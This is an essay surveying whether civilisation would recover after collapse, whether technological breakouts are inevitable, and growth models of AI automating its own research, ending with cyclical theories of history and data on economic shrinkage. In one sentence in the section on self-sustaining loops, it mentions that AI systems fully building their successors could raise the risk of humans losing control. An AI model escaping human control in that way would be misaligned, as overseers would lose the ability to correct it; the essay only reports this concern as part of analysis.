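Fuel is the most obvious problem. In *Could we reboot a modern civilisation without fossil fuels?*, the astrobiologist Dartnell (2015) considers whether survivors could industrialize again without coal, oil and gas. His answer, quoted in Long Now's *How hard would it be to restart civilization from scratch*, is "maybe – but it would be extremely difficult". Fossil fuels power vehicles and generate electricity, and they also provide most of the heat that industry uses to smelt metal, make glass and concrete, and synthesize fertilizer. Dartnell thinks the best substitute may be to burn wood for heat and generate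 electricity from renewable sources, which would work only for a fairly small population.

Charcoal could replace coal for some uses. *Re-making a post-apocalyptic world sans fossil fuels?* (Lall, 2015) presents Brazil, which makes iron with charcoal, as the answer to the problem. The philosopher William MacAskill was less reassured. When he recommended Dartnell's essay in 2022, he singled out a world that has used up its fossil fuels as an exception and called the essay's conclusion unfortunate.

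Survivors of the next collapse might still have coal, however. In an interview with the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, Dartnell says that people have already extracted the easily accessible oil, but a lot of coal remains close to the surface in places such as China and Russia. If each new civilization burned some of it, later recoveries would be harder than the first.

Using metals, by contrast, does not destroy them. Dartnell points out that a thousand years after a collapse, people could smelt the corroded frame of a skyscraper with the methods used on ore in the 1600s and 1700s. Old concrete would be less useful, since it would survive mainly as lumps of rock.

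Knowledge might save survivors even more time. Dartnell's favourite example is germ theory, the discovery that microscopic organisms cause infectious disease. He made glass in a weekend from beach sand, seashells and soda ash, and notes that someone could shape such glass into a lens and build a microscope. The Romans could have done this if they had known how. Survivors who knew could skip centuries of trial and error. They would also know that aircraft and computers are possible, which the original inventors had to find out.

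But Dartnell thinks existing libraries are a poor guide to rebuilding, because they may explain how industry makes something today but not how to get there from nothing. The designer Thomas Thwaites found out how hard that is when he tried to build a toaster from raw materials. Long Now recounts that he smelted ore and made plastic from oil, and the finished toaster worked for thirty seconds. Alexander Rose, then Long Now's executive director, adds that the ruins of Egyptian, Mayan and Roman engineering were of little use without a society able to maintain them.

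On balance, the evidence that civilisation could recover from a single collapse is fairly encouraging. 80,000 Hours' *Civilisation resilience* reports that Luisa Rodriguez found recovery relatively likely after even the worst catastrophes, if they left survivors. These conclusions are tentative. In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction?*, Rodriguez calls her work on that question a first step, not a decisive one. Nobody has observed a recovery from a global collapse, and severe warming lasting thousands of years could make farming harder for survivors than it was for the first farmers.

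The breakout argument also requires more than recovery. A civilization could return to today's level a hundred times and collapse each time before advancing further. The chance of a breakout in a given cycle is the chance of recovering multiplied by the chance of then crossing the threshold, and the literature on rebuilding mostly covers the chance of recovering.

Slow recoveries would make extinction more likely too. Suppose natural hazards such as asteroids and supervolcanoes have a 1 in 100,000 chance of wiping out humanity each year. The risk of extinction is then about 1% during a 1,000-year recovery, but about 26% during a 30,000-year one. Books that shorten the recovery would therefore make an eventual breakout more likely, which matters even to someone who does not care when it happens.

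A breakout is less likely to ever happen if its chance keeps falling than if it falls only once. Baum and colleagues tentatively expect the loss of fuel to make each civilization smaller than the last. If the chance of a breakout therefore started at 10% and halved with every cycle, the chances would add up to only 20%, and about 81% of histories would never break out, even with no risk of extinction. But fuel can run out only once, and forests, rivers and wind renew themselves. If the chance instead fell from 10% to 1% after the first collapse and then stayed there, breakout would again be certain in the absence of extinction. With a 3% chance of extinction in every cycle, about 32% of histories would break out, compared with 77% if the chance had stayed at 10%.

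Those figures are invented, but they show why the current civilization's attempt may matter more than any later one. In the last example, the current attempt accounts for almost a third of all breakouts.

### Crossings that civilization can undo

Some arguments require a civilization to cross a technological threshold only once. Bostrom counts superintelligent machines among the possible causes of extinction. If one killed everybody, the consequences would be permanent even if that level of technology were later lost. An argument that advanced AI will give people long and happy lives for millions of years also requires civilization to stay above the threshold.

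Bostrom concedes that a posthuman civilization might slide back, but the yearly chance of this might fall once the civilization has survived the most dangerous new technologies and established self-sustaining colonies in space. A superintelligent system could also help the civilization foresee and avoid disasters.

But a falling chance of reversion is not always enough to prevent it, just as a breakout can be certain even though its chance keeps falling. If the chance of reverting is 0.1% every year, only 37% of posthuman civilizations last 1,000 years without doing so, and fewer than 1% last 5,000. If the chance falls as 1/(*i* + 1), where *i* is the number of years since the crossing, reversion is still certain. If it falls as 1/(*i* + 1)², half of these civilizations never revert. Anyone who uses the breakout argument to show that humanity will become posthuman therefore has to explain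 why the same reasoning does not also show that it will revert. The explanation would have to be some form of *lock-in*, a state of institutions or values that persists for a very long time once reached.

Repeated crossings might still be very valuable. If civilization had a 1% chance of rising above the threshold in each period it spent below, and a 1% chance of falling back in each period it spent above, it would spend half its time above the threshold in the long run. If the chance of falling back were 0.1%, it would spend about 91% of its time above it.

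### Why "eventually" gives no date

Bostrom sets timescales aside when he argues that hard problems get solved given enough time. He asks those who doubt that certain technologies will ever arrive whether they mean never, or only not within 50, 200 or 10,000 years. This is a fair challenge to their doubt, but it doesn't show that the technologies will arrive soon.

The 69 cycles in the first example would take 69,000 years if each lasted 1,000 years, and 690,000 years if each lasted 10,000. In the second example, where the chance of a breakout falls as 1/(*i* + 1), a breakout is certain, and half of all histories have one in the first cycle. But extremely long waits are common enough among the rest to make the average wait infinite.

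Civilization also has limited time on Earth. If the planet stayed habitable for another billion years, there would be room for 100,000 cycles of 10,000 years each. A one-in-a-million chance of breakout per cycle would be enough if time were endless, but over 100,000 cycles it would produce a breakout in only about 10% of histories.

The claim that machine intelligence will eventually cross a threshold can survive many failed predictions of when. Bostrom noted that the expected date of the singularity had receded by roughly a year every year. In 1965 Good expected it before 2000, in 1993 Vinge expected it before 2023, and in 2005 Kurzweil expected it by 2045. The first two dates have passed, which counts against those forecasts but is almost no evidence against a breakout within 100,000 years. Anyone who expects a breakout this century needs separate evidence about the speed of progress, such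 as measurements of current AI systems or a model of how AI would accelerate research.

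## Growth models in which AI improves research

Economists can use growth models to estimate how much AI could speed up research. In these models, Good's feedback loop depends on how much extra research effort speeds up discovery and how quickly discoveries get harder to make.

I. J. Good wrote that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow once a machine could design better machines. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) replies that it may not follow if each improvement is harder to find than the last. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 10% better, which designs one that is 5% better, then 2.5%, and so on. Progress never stops or reverses, but no machine is ever more than about 21% better than the first.

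### The research equation

Most recent models of the loop start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains how economists apply it to AI. It can be written as

growth rate of *A* = δ × *L*^λ × *A*^(−β).

Here *A* is the level of technology, *L* is research effort and δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ measures how much more progress comes from having more researchers working at the same time. Ord takes it to be at most 1, because researchers duplicate one another's work. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress, and if it is 0.5, doubling the number raises the rate by only about 41%. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of technology halves the growth rate that the same researchers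 can achieve.

With a fixed number of researchers and β above zero, growth keeps slowing. Steady exponential growth therefore requires more and more research effort. Each doubling of effort supports λ/β doublings of technology, and this ratio is called the *returns to research*. If it is 0.5 and effort doubles every 20 years, technology doubles every 40 years.

Now suppose AI does all the research. In the models that Ord discusses, *A* is the efficiency with which AI software uses computing power, so doubling *A* lets twice as many AI researchers run on the same chips. Research effort then rises in proportion to *A*, and the equation becomes

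growth rate of *A* = constant × *A*^(λ − β).

Growth accelerates if λ is greater than β, meaning that returns to research are above 1. It is exponential if the two are equal and slows down if λ is smaller. The table shows how long a given improvement takes when λ is 1 and the first doubling takes one year.

| Total improvement | β = 0.8 | β = 1 | β = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-fold (5 doublings) | 3.9 years | 5 years | 6.7 years |
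| About a thousandfold (10) | 5.8 years | 10 years | 20 years |
| About a millionfold (20) | 7.2 years | 20 years | 101 years |
| About a billionfold (30) | 7.6 years | 30 years | 424 years |

When β is 0.8, each doubling takes about 13% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes one year, infinitely many doublings would take 1/(1 − 2^(−0.2)), or about 7.7 years. When β is 1.2, each doubling takes about 15% longer than the one before. Technology still passes every level eventually, so progress is open-ended even though the growth rate keeps falling.

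An argument that requires a thousandfold improvement within 25 years holds in all three columns, while one that requires a billionfold improvement this century holds only in the first two. Whether λ exceeds β therefore strongly affects how fast a transformation happens, but has much less effect on whether a modest threshold is ever crossed.

Ord points out that if *A* is efficiency, these models of an "intelligence explosion" describe an explosion in the amount of AI labour, and that nobody has yet properly modelled an explosion in intelligence itself. He thinks they may still be a useful lower bound, because the AIs doing the research could also choose to work on making their successors more intelligent.

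### Why nobody needs the infinity

Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. A curve that heads towards infinity can still describe progress well for a while, just as an exponential describes the early part of an S-curve. Eventually AI would reach some ceiling, perhaps set by its training data, the design of its chips or the energy available from the sun.

A less familiar obstacle is the time each round of improvement takes, which Ord calls the *generation time*. The equation treats improvement as continuous, but developers have to build and train a new system before it can help design the next one. If each round takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many rounds fit in before any given date, so capability cannot become infinite by then, however large each improvement is. Infinite growth requires the generation time to shrink towards zero quickly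 enough, which Ord considers highly unlikely.

Limiting how fast progress can go makes little practical difference in a model that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. Computing speed first doubles in two years. AI researchers running on the faster computers need only one year for the next doubling, then six months, and so on, so speed becomes infinite after four years. If we add the rule that no doubling can take less than a month, the first five doublings still take just under four years. Speed then doubles every month, rising about 4,000-fold in a year instead of becoming infinite.

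Ord finds a similar sequence plausible for AI. Progress would start at the speed of human research, accelerate as AI took over, continue exponentially at the speed of machines, and finally level off. He also warns that a constant tenfold speed-up could be dangerous even though it wouldn't change the basic shape of the curve, because it would fit a decade of ordinary progress into every year.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse base their case on a finite burst of this kind, arguing that AI could drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. They estimate that human research effort grows by about 4% a year, while AI labour could grow about 25-fold. This is because each year developers have about 2.5 times as much computing power for running AI systems and use it about ten times as efficiently. If AI's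 contribution matched that of human researchers and then kept growing at this rate, total research effort would be about 13 times as large a year later.

They expect *effective training compute*, which combines the computing power used in training with the efficiency of the software, to grow by another factor of ten million over a decade. That is about fivefold a year, compared with more than tenfold now. Their conclusion therefore holds even if AI's growth slows by half or more, as long as AI gets good enough at research first.

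### Whether history has already accelerated this way

Economists have used the same loop to explain growth in the distant past, with people in place of AI systems. A larger population has more ideas, which improve technology, and better technology feeds more people. As Ord recounts, Michael Kremer found in 1993 that over the last million years the human population's growth rate was roughly proportional to its size. If that relationship held exactly, each doubling would take half as long as the last, and the population would become infinite within a finite time.

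This pattern has not held. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad 2024) cites a well-known 1960 model that predicted an infinite population by 2026. The world's population grew from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, but growth then slowed, and the paper cites a United Nations projection that the population will level off at around 11 billion by 2100. The usual explanation is that people in richer societies have fewer children, so better technology no longer produces more researchers. People who expect AI to restart the acceleration can accept this explanation, because a richer society can still build more chips to run AI.

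Other researchers have fitted different curves to the same history. Robin Hanson's *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000) describes a series of eras (foraging, farming and industry), each with steady exponential growth at a much faster rate than the last. On this view the world could be due for another jump, but two transitions are very little evidence for predicting a third.

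David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) adds random shocks to a model of accelerating growth, so output can fall, and the model assumes something closer to upward drift than to monotonic progress. This matters because critics sometimes treat any forecast of explosive growth as a claim that progress never reverses.

Ben Garfinkel objected in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) that estimates of population and output in early history are largely guesswork, too rough to show whether growth accelerated smoothly for thousands of years or stayed slow until a sudden change around the Industrial Revolution. If he is right, the record gives little support to any particular growth curve. It is still good evidence that growth can speed up enormously, since the modern economy has grown far faster than any ancient economy could have sustained.

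### A shrinking population of researchers

If people remain the source of new ideas and the population keeps shrinking, the same equation implies that technology will level off, as Charles Jones concluded in *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022). If λ and β are both 1, technology currently improves by 2% a year, and the number of researchers shrinks by 1% a year, then progress is monotonic but not open-ended. Technology keeps improving, but by less each year, and its level approaches a limit of three times today's.

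A larger share of people could become researchers, which would postpone the plateau but not prevent it if the population kept shrinking. AI is a more lasting solution because the supply of AI labour depends on chips and electricity instead of births. But AI would have to replace researchers almost completely. If some essential part of the work still required people, their falling number would eventually limit progress.

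### Falling research productivity

Thorstad mainly argues against the claim that AI will improve itself at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He grants that machines may come close to human intelligence, but thinks that such fast and sustained growth would be extraordinary, so the claim needs correspondingly strong evidence. One reason he doubts it is that good ideas get harder to find. Between the 1950s and the 2000s, the number of drugs that American regulators approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research fell from over forty to less than one. In agriculture, research spending in developed countries rose by more than 60% between 1971 and 1991, while the growth of crop yields fell by 15%.

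Thorstad also cites the economist Nicholas Bloom and co-authors (2020), who found that research productivity in the semiconductor industry fell by a factor of eighteen between 1971 and 2014. Moore's law continued to hold only because the industry put vastly more labour and money into research. Thorstad takes this as evidence that improving AI will also get harder.

It probably will, but the research equation already allows for that through β. The outcome depends on whether technology improves by more than enough to compensate. Over those 43 years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times. If research effort rose eighteen-fold to offset the fall in productivity, it doubled just over four times. Each doubling of effort therefore came with about five doublings of the technology, so returns to research were far above the threshold of 1.

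The example shows why falling research productivity is not enough to rule out an explosion. Even in the first column of the table, where progress accelerates most, the same amount of research effort becomes less productive with each doubling. The example does not mean that AI systems could have kept Moore's law accelerating by themselves, because a chip with twice as many transistors does not do twice as much research, and somebody has to pay for and build new factories.

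Thorstad is more convincing when he warns, as Modis does, that rapid growth may not last. His case is also stronger against a sudden transformation than against a gradual one. He notes that if intelligence doubled every two years, it would take twenty years to increase a thousandfold, which is too slow for an explosion but very fast for an argument about the next few centuries.

He and Ord see a further problem with the word "thousandfold", because there is no agreed scale of intelligence. In Ord's example, chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the usual rating scale but exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent. A claim that intelligence will grow exponentially is therefore hard to test until somebody specifies the scale. Ord shows that switching between a measure and its logarithm does not change whether growth becomes infinite, but hardly anybody expects infinite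 growth.

### Bottlenecks

The simplest equation assumes that AI can do all the research. If AI cannot speed up an essential step, that step limits how fast research can go. Suppose a project takes 100 days and AI can do 90 days of the work instantly. The project still takes 10 days, so research is ten times as fast, however intelligent the AI becomes. If AI could do 99 days of the work, research would be 100 times as fast.

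Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones worked out in 2017 when automation can make growth accelerate despite such limits. Benjamin Jones (2025) argues that AI's effect on a field depends on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how much the remaining tasks limit overall progress. If those remaining tasks limit progress enough, high scores on the automated tasks are a poor guide to the total speed-up.

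Computing power for experiments could be the scarcest input to AI research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing power in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs. If every new idea requires a large experiment, a million AI researchers may not make much more progress than a thousand with the same total computing power. Economists have tried to measure how far extra researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power, but their results are inconclusive.

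Some ideas may also help only in larger systems. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that software has been improving AI training about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. AI researchers might therefore invent good methods that are of little use until someone builds a bigger computer.

A third limit, that some research steps must follow others, applies even with abundant chips. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, asks us to imagine a factory whose owner wants to double its productivity. No number of engineers could do this in ten minutes, because they have to identify changes, try them and then build on the results. The usual research equation has no such limit, so enough researchers can make progress as fast as one likes, even if λ is well below 1.

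Better tools for dividing up and coordinating work would raise the limit, so Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, asks how quickly those tools improve. If they keep pace with the number of AI researchers, the usual forecast holds. If they improve more slowly but still outpace the rest of technology, an explosion happens later. If they improve only enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, growth might settle at a higher constant rate. Trammell still thinks that automating research will probably cause a technological explosion, but he argues that past data on software progress cannot establish this.

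A good reply to the bottleneck argument is that the set of tasks AI can do is not fixed. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, find that bottlenecks do not prevent an explosion if AI takes over the remaining tasks quickly enough. In the 100-day project, progress can keep accelerating if the ten days shrink to one, then to a tenth of a day, and so on. This requires the last tasks to be about as easy to automate as the earlier ones, but they may be last because they are the hardest.

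Davidson and colleagues also include the rest of the economy. AI raises output, some of the extra output pays for more research and chips, and these produce better AI. In their simple simulation based on trends in AI, automating all software research and 5% of research in other sectors makes growth infinite within six years. The Hear This Idea interview *Tamay Besiroglu on Explosive Growth from AI* covers a related argument from *increasing returns to scale*. Doubling the number of workers and machines doubles output even with the same technology. If the larger economy also discovers better technology, output more than doubles. Human populations cannot grow fast enough to exploit this for long, but a population of AI workers might.

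Forethought, a research organization, has estimated how likely each of three feedback loops is to keep AI progress accelerating on its own once AI research is automated. It puts the chance at about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. These figures are judgements, not measurements. They also show a trade-off between speed and reliability, because chip production has the best odds but requires people or robots to build factories, which takes time.

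### Whether the loop already sustains itself

AI helps with AI research today and has been improving quickly, but the second fact does not follow from the first. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes rapid progress from progress that amplifies itself. In its model, more productive researchers can speed up progress without strengthening the feedback loop. The research equation has the same property, since a higher δ raises the growth rate without affecting whether λ exceeds β. A loop could also become self-amplifying before anybody sees progress accelerate.

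Cunningham and colleagues have made the most direct attempt to measure the loop. They ask whether AI progress would accelerate if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing. Three quantities, multiplied together, have to exceed 1:

returns to research × effect of AI capability on research effort × effect of software efficiency on AI capability.

For the first quantity, they assume that software efficiency and research effort have both been tripling every year, so the returns are about 1. For the third, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index and a historical estimate of 6.5, which means that doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. The second quantity therefore has to be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point on the index has to raise research effort by at least about 15%.

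They then estimate the actual figure. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers any faster. Anthropic's staff later reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. At that rate, each doubling of software efficiency would raise research effort by about 48%, less than the 100% needed for the loop to reach the threshold.

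The estimate could easily be wrong in either direction. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and a survey of technical workers found gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain over 16 points would be about 4% per point. But Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that software efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. With the same growth in research effort, that figure would lower the threshold to about 7%, and the loop would already sustain itself. The calculation is more useful for showing which quantities matter than for showing that the world is safely below the threshold.

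The effect of each point is probably also rising. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from OpenAI's GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. An average over a year and a half would hide a recent increase. Two of the co-authors write in a note for METR (2026) that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

AI companies publish figures that suggest they use AI heavily, but few of these figures measure the speed of research. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, Anthropic reports that Claude writes 80% of the company's code, up from less than 5% before it released a preview of its coding tool, and that each engineer adds eight times as much code per day as in 2024. OpenAI says that the share of its research computing power used for AI coding grew 100-fold in six months. More code does not necessarily mean more discoveries, and a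 share that started very small may still be small after growing 100-fold. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* still treats AI systems that fully build their own successors as a serious prospect that could increase the risk of humans losing control.

A comparison of research decisions comes closer to what the equation requires. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic compared its models' choices about what to do next in AI research with its human researchers' choices. The 2025 models' choices were better half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview's were better 64% of the time in April 2026. Anthropic was assessing its own product, but the comparison concerns research judgement, which many people expected to remain a human strength.

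METR has tested AI on a small research problem with a clear measure of success. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and 82 successive improvements have made training 33 times as fast. The Decoder reports METR's very uncertain estimate that each 1% gain took people about 16 hours of work, mostly on ideas that failed. METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each in computing power to improve on a highly optimized version from March 2026. AI agents had made only small contributions so far. The test was hard because the easiest improvements had already been made, but a self-sustaining loop of AI improving AI research would have to keep working under the same conditions.

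Even a self-sustaining loop might improve only some of AI's capabilities. Cunningham and colleagues separate the *narrow* capabilities that help with AI research from the *broad* ones that raise economic output. AI might improve rapidly at coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, while remaining mediocre at messier work. They cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. So capability could accelerate well before output does. None of these models measures welfare.

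### What the models do need

The research equation contains no term for forgetting, so technology in it can never decline. The argument does not require this simplification. Ord notes that slightly more complex equations allow capability to dip for a while before it takes off. When β is 0.8, a disaster that destroyed half of the technology after the tenth doubling would delay progress by about three and a half months, if the chips and the people who run them survived.

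Continual losses are more dangerous than a single one, as with Bostrom's box of sand. Suppose research improves technology by 2% a year when technology is at its present level, while society forgets 1% of it each year. If β exceeds λ by 0.2, progress stops at 32 times the present level, where the losses cancel the gains. If λ exceeds β by 0.2, growth still accelerates. But if society forgets 3% a year, technology declines even when λ exceeds β by 0.2, and the decline slows research further. Only a civilization that started at more than about 7.6 times the present level would avoid this decline.

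Besides retaining ideas, people have to maintain the inputs to research. Chips wear out, data centres need electricity, and both need funding from investors or customers. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Such obstacles could slow progress even if the returns to research were high. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) expect frictions of some kind to bend any explosive curve into an S-curve eventually, but they regard the point where it would bend as unknown.

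Finally, returns to research have to stay high enough for as long as the conclusion requires. Cunningham and colleagues think that AI progress is likely to come in *growth spurts*, because AI will speed up some parts of the work until the other parts hold it back. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast on that chip. Suppose β is 0.8 for the first five doublings and then rises to 1.2, so that the acceleration ends after 3.9 years. Technology still reaches a thousand times its starting level after 7.7 years, so the spurt is enough for an argument that needs only that much improvement. Reaching a million times the starting level takes about 31 years.

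## Cyclical theories of history and the record of reversals

Cyclical theories of history hold that growth itself causes the collapse that follows, whereas growth models usually treat collapse as an interruption from outside. If the cyclical theories are right, a long period of success may signal that collapse is near, and we can't estimate the danger by treating disasters as chance events.

The idea is at least as old as the Greek historian Polybius, who thought in the second century BC that governments decay in a fixed order. Kingship turns into tyranny, aristocracy into oligarchy and democracy into mob rule, until a strong man restores monarchy. In the fourteenth century, the North African historian Ibn Khaldun explained the fall of dynasties by a loss of group loyalty. In his account, a desert tribe conquers a rich city, luxury wears away the tribe's loyalty within about four generations,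 and another tribe replaces it. In the eighteenth century, Giambattista Vico described nations that pass through ages of gods, heroes and men and then start again. In the twentieth century, Oswald Spengler compared cultures to organisms that live for about a thousand years, and Arnold Toynbee argued that civilizations break down when their leaders stop responding creatively to new challenges.

Most of these theories leave room for progress. Polybius and Ibn Khaldun described cycles of governments and dynasties, and a new dynasty can keep all the techniques of the old one. Toynbee compared the rise and fall of civilizations to turning wheels that carry a vehicle forward. Spengler is the main exception, since he denied that humanity as a whole had any direction.

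There is also a purely logical argument for cycles. As Bostrom notes, a closed system with finitely many possible states must eventually either settle into one of them or start repeating itself. But the repetition may take far longer than the 200,000 years or so that our species has existed. Even a system of 300 on/off switches could pass through about 10^90 states before repeating. A useful cyclical theory therefore needs a mechanism that turns growth into decline within centuries, and three modern theories each propose one.

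### Population, elites and the state

In *Secular Cycles* (2009), Peter Turchin, a biologist who turned to history, and the historian Sergey Nefedov tried to explain why long periods of expansion in farming societies gave way to long periods of stagnation and decline. A full cycle typically lasts two to three centuries. Their theory builds on the sociologist Jack Goldstone's work on revolutions.

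At the start, there are few people and plenty of land. Wages are high, peasants eat well and can afford their taxes, and both the population and the state's revenue grow. Eventually there are too many people for the land, so wages fall while rents and food prices rise. Landowners benefit, and the elite grows richer and more numerous.

Eventually there are more would-be members of the elite than estates and offices to support them, which Turchin calls *elite overproduction*. They compete with one another, take more from the peasants and look to the state for jobs. But the state is short of money, because it has more people to govern and its impoverished subjects have little left to tax. Discontented nobles form factions, the government loses control, and civil war, famine and disease reduce the population. Land is then plentiful again, but recovery often doesn't begin until the fighting has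 reduced the size of the elite as well.

Turchin and Nefedov divide one English cycle into an expansion from 1150 to 1260, a period of growing hardship until 1315, a crisis until 1400 and a depression until 1485. Unrest also comes in shorter waves, and the damage each one does depends on the phase of the longer cycle. The review of the book at Slate Star Codex Abridged gives the Roman Republic as an example. The violence around the death of the reformer Tiberius Gracchus in 133 BC was fairly limited, but the outbreaks about 40 and 80 years later were civil wars.

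The Black Death, which reached England in 1348, looks like an accident that no theory of wages and elites could predict. In *Structural-Demographic Theory*, Turchin answers such objections with Goldstone's comparison between revolutions and earthquakes, in which pressure builds slowly until a sudden event releases it. The comparison is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to refute unless someone measures the pressure separately. Otherwise, whenever a state survives a shock, a believer can say the pressure must have been low. Turchin has tried to solve this with an index that combines popular hardship, competition among elites and weak state finances.

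In the theory, progress is not smooth, but each cycle can start from a higher level than the last. *Secular Cycles and Millennial Trends* (Korotayev, Zinkina and Andreev, 2016) even argues that the cycles help to produce the rise. When land runs short, farmers have the strongest reason to adopt methods that get more food from it. These methods only postpone the collapse, but they survive it, so the next population can grow larger. Infrastructure also outlasts the empire that built it and gives the next empire a head start. China's population fell many times over two millennia, yet its peaks rose from about 60 million around the year 2 to more than 400 million by 1850.

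Their tests found that empires expanded while their populations were growing quickly and living relatively well, as the theory predicts. This is evidence that the phases of the cycle go together, but it does not establish that the cycles cause the long rise, which could have a separate cause. The tests also use data on nine cycles, rank each phase as higher or lower instead of measuring it precisely, and rely almost entirely on China for population figures.

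Turchin has also adapted the theory to industrial societies. In *A Structural-Demographic Analysis of American History* (2013), he dates one complete American cycle from about 1780 to 1930 and places the present in a second. In 2010 he forecast that political instability in the United States would peak around 2020. He appears to have been right, but a single forecast of such a broad kind of event is weak evidence. The first American cycle included a civil war, yet over the same 150 years the country went from sailing ships to aeroplanes. A cycle in wages and political order can therefore coincide with an almost uninterrupted rise in technological capability.

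### Diminishing returns to complexity

The archaeologist Joseph Tainter proposed a different mechanism in *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988). In Bostrom's summary, societies need food, energy and other resources, and they may secure them by adding officials, infrastructure, armies and colonies. People tend to adopt the best solutions first, so each later addition brings less benefit for the resources it uses.

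Suppose a kingdom adds layers of administration, each consuming 4 units of grain a year. The first layer yields 10 units by organizing irrigation, the second yields 8, and so on.

| Layers | Yield of the newest layer | Total yield | Total cost | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| 2 | 8 | 18 | 8 | 10 |
| 3 | 6 | 24 | 12 | 12 |
| 4 | 4 | 28 | 16 | 12 |
| 5 | 2 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
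| 6 | 0 | 30 | 24 | 6 |

The six-layer kingdom produces more in total than the three-layer kingdom and probably looks more impressive. But a war that uses up 8 units of grain would ruin it, while the three-layer kingdom would have grain left over after the same war. Historians might blame the war for the collapse, even though the kingdom had survived worse wars.

Tainter's main example is Rome. Conquest paid well at first, and after seizing the treasure of Macedonia in 167 BC, Rome stopped levying direct tax on its citizens in Italy. Later, few rich neighbours remained within reach, and the emperors had to pay for the defence of a long frontier from each year's harvest. They covered part of the cost by putting less and less silver in the coins. By the end, Tainter argues, many subjects gained so little from the empire that they had no reason to save it.

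The theory limits complexity only for a given source of energy. A new source, such as coal, can raise the surplus at every level of complexity, so a later society may become far more complex than the one that collapsed. Tainter is less optimistic about how long this can continue, because he thinks research also has diminishing returns. But in the growth models discussed earlier, progress can still accelerate when ideas get harder to find, provided research effort grows quickly enough.

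The greatest weakness of the theory is that nobody has a good measure of complexity or of what it yields. The table shows the kingdom passing its best point, but historians can't reliably locate that point for real states. A historian who knows that a state fell can usually find some expensive institution to blame. To support the theory, the historian would also need to show that states that lasted had fewer such institutions.

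### Inequality and extraction

Luke Kemp, who researches catastrophic risk, puts more of the blame on rulers. Wismayer (2025) reports in *Humanity's Endgame* that Kemp drops the word "civilization" early in his book *Goliath's Curse* because he sees little civil in how states arise or survive. He instead calls them "Goliaths", meaning hierarchies in which some people dominate others to control energy and labour. His favourite illustration is a 5,000-year-old carving of Narmer, the first king of Egypt, about to club a rival to death.

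Kemp thinks Goliaths arise where rulers can seize stored wealth such as grain, monopolize the best weapons and stop people from leaving. Once in power, the elite takes a growing share of what others produce. Its members compete for status, corrupt the institutions they control and exhaust the land. Ordinary people become poorer and have less reason to defend the state, so the state falls to a drought or invasion it could once have survived. Competition among elites matters here as it does for Turchin, but Kemp's cycle does not depend on population outgrowing the land.

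One calculation supports the picture of extreme extraction. According to Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024), wealth inequality in the late western Roman Empire was about three-quarters of the theoretical maximum, at which one person would own everything beyond what the rest need to survive. But Rome had been very unequal for centuries before it fell, so the theory needs evidence that more equal states lasted longer under similar conditions.

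Kemp's account separates capability from welfare more sharply than the other two. If a state mainly extracts wealth from its subjects, its collapse may leave most of them better off, even as writing, monuments and long-distance trade disappear. He accepts that Goliaths have become larger and better armed over the past 5,000 years. He fears that today's global Goliath is heading for disaster, and thinks the long rise in capability makes the next fall more dangerous.

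### How often economies shrink

Some of the most detailed measurements of reversals come from economic history. In *Growing, Shrinking, and Long-Run Economic Performance* (2025), Broadberry and Wallis separate the years in which an economy's output per person grew from the years in which it shrank. If output grows in a share *f* of years, at an average rate *g*, and shrinks in the rest at an average rate *s*, then

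average growth = *f* × *g* − (1 − *f*) × *s*.

A hypothetical economy that grows by 3% in 55 years of a century and shrinks by 3% in the other 45 has average growth of 0.3% a year (0.55 × 3% − 0.45 × 3%). The table compares it with three others.

| Economy | Growing years | Rate of growth | Shrinking years | Rate of shrinking | Average growth | Output after a century |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
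| Original | 55 | 3% | 45 | 3% | 0.3% | 1.3 times |
| Milder falls | 55 | 3% | 45 | 1% | 1.2% | 3.2 times |
| Rarer falls | 85 | 3% | 15 | 3% | 2.1% | 7.8 times |
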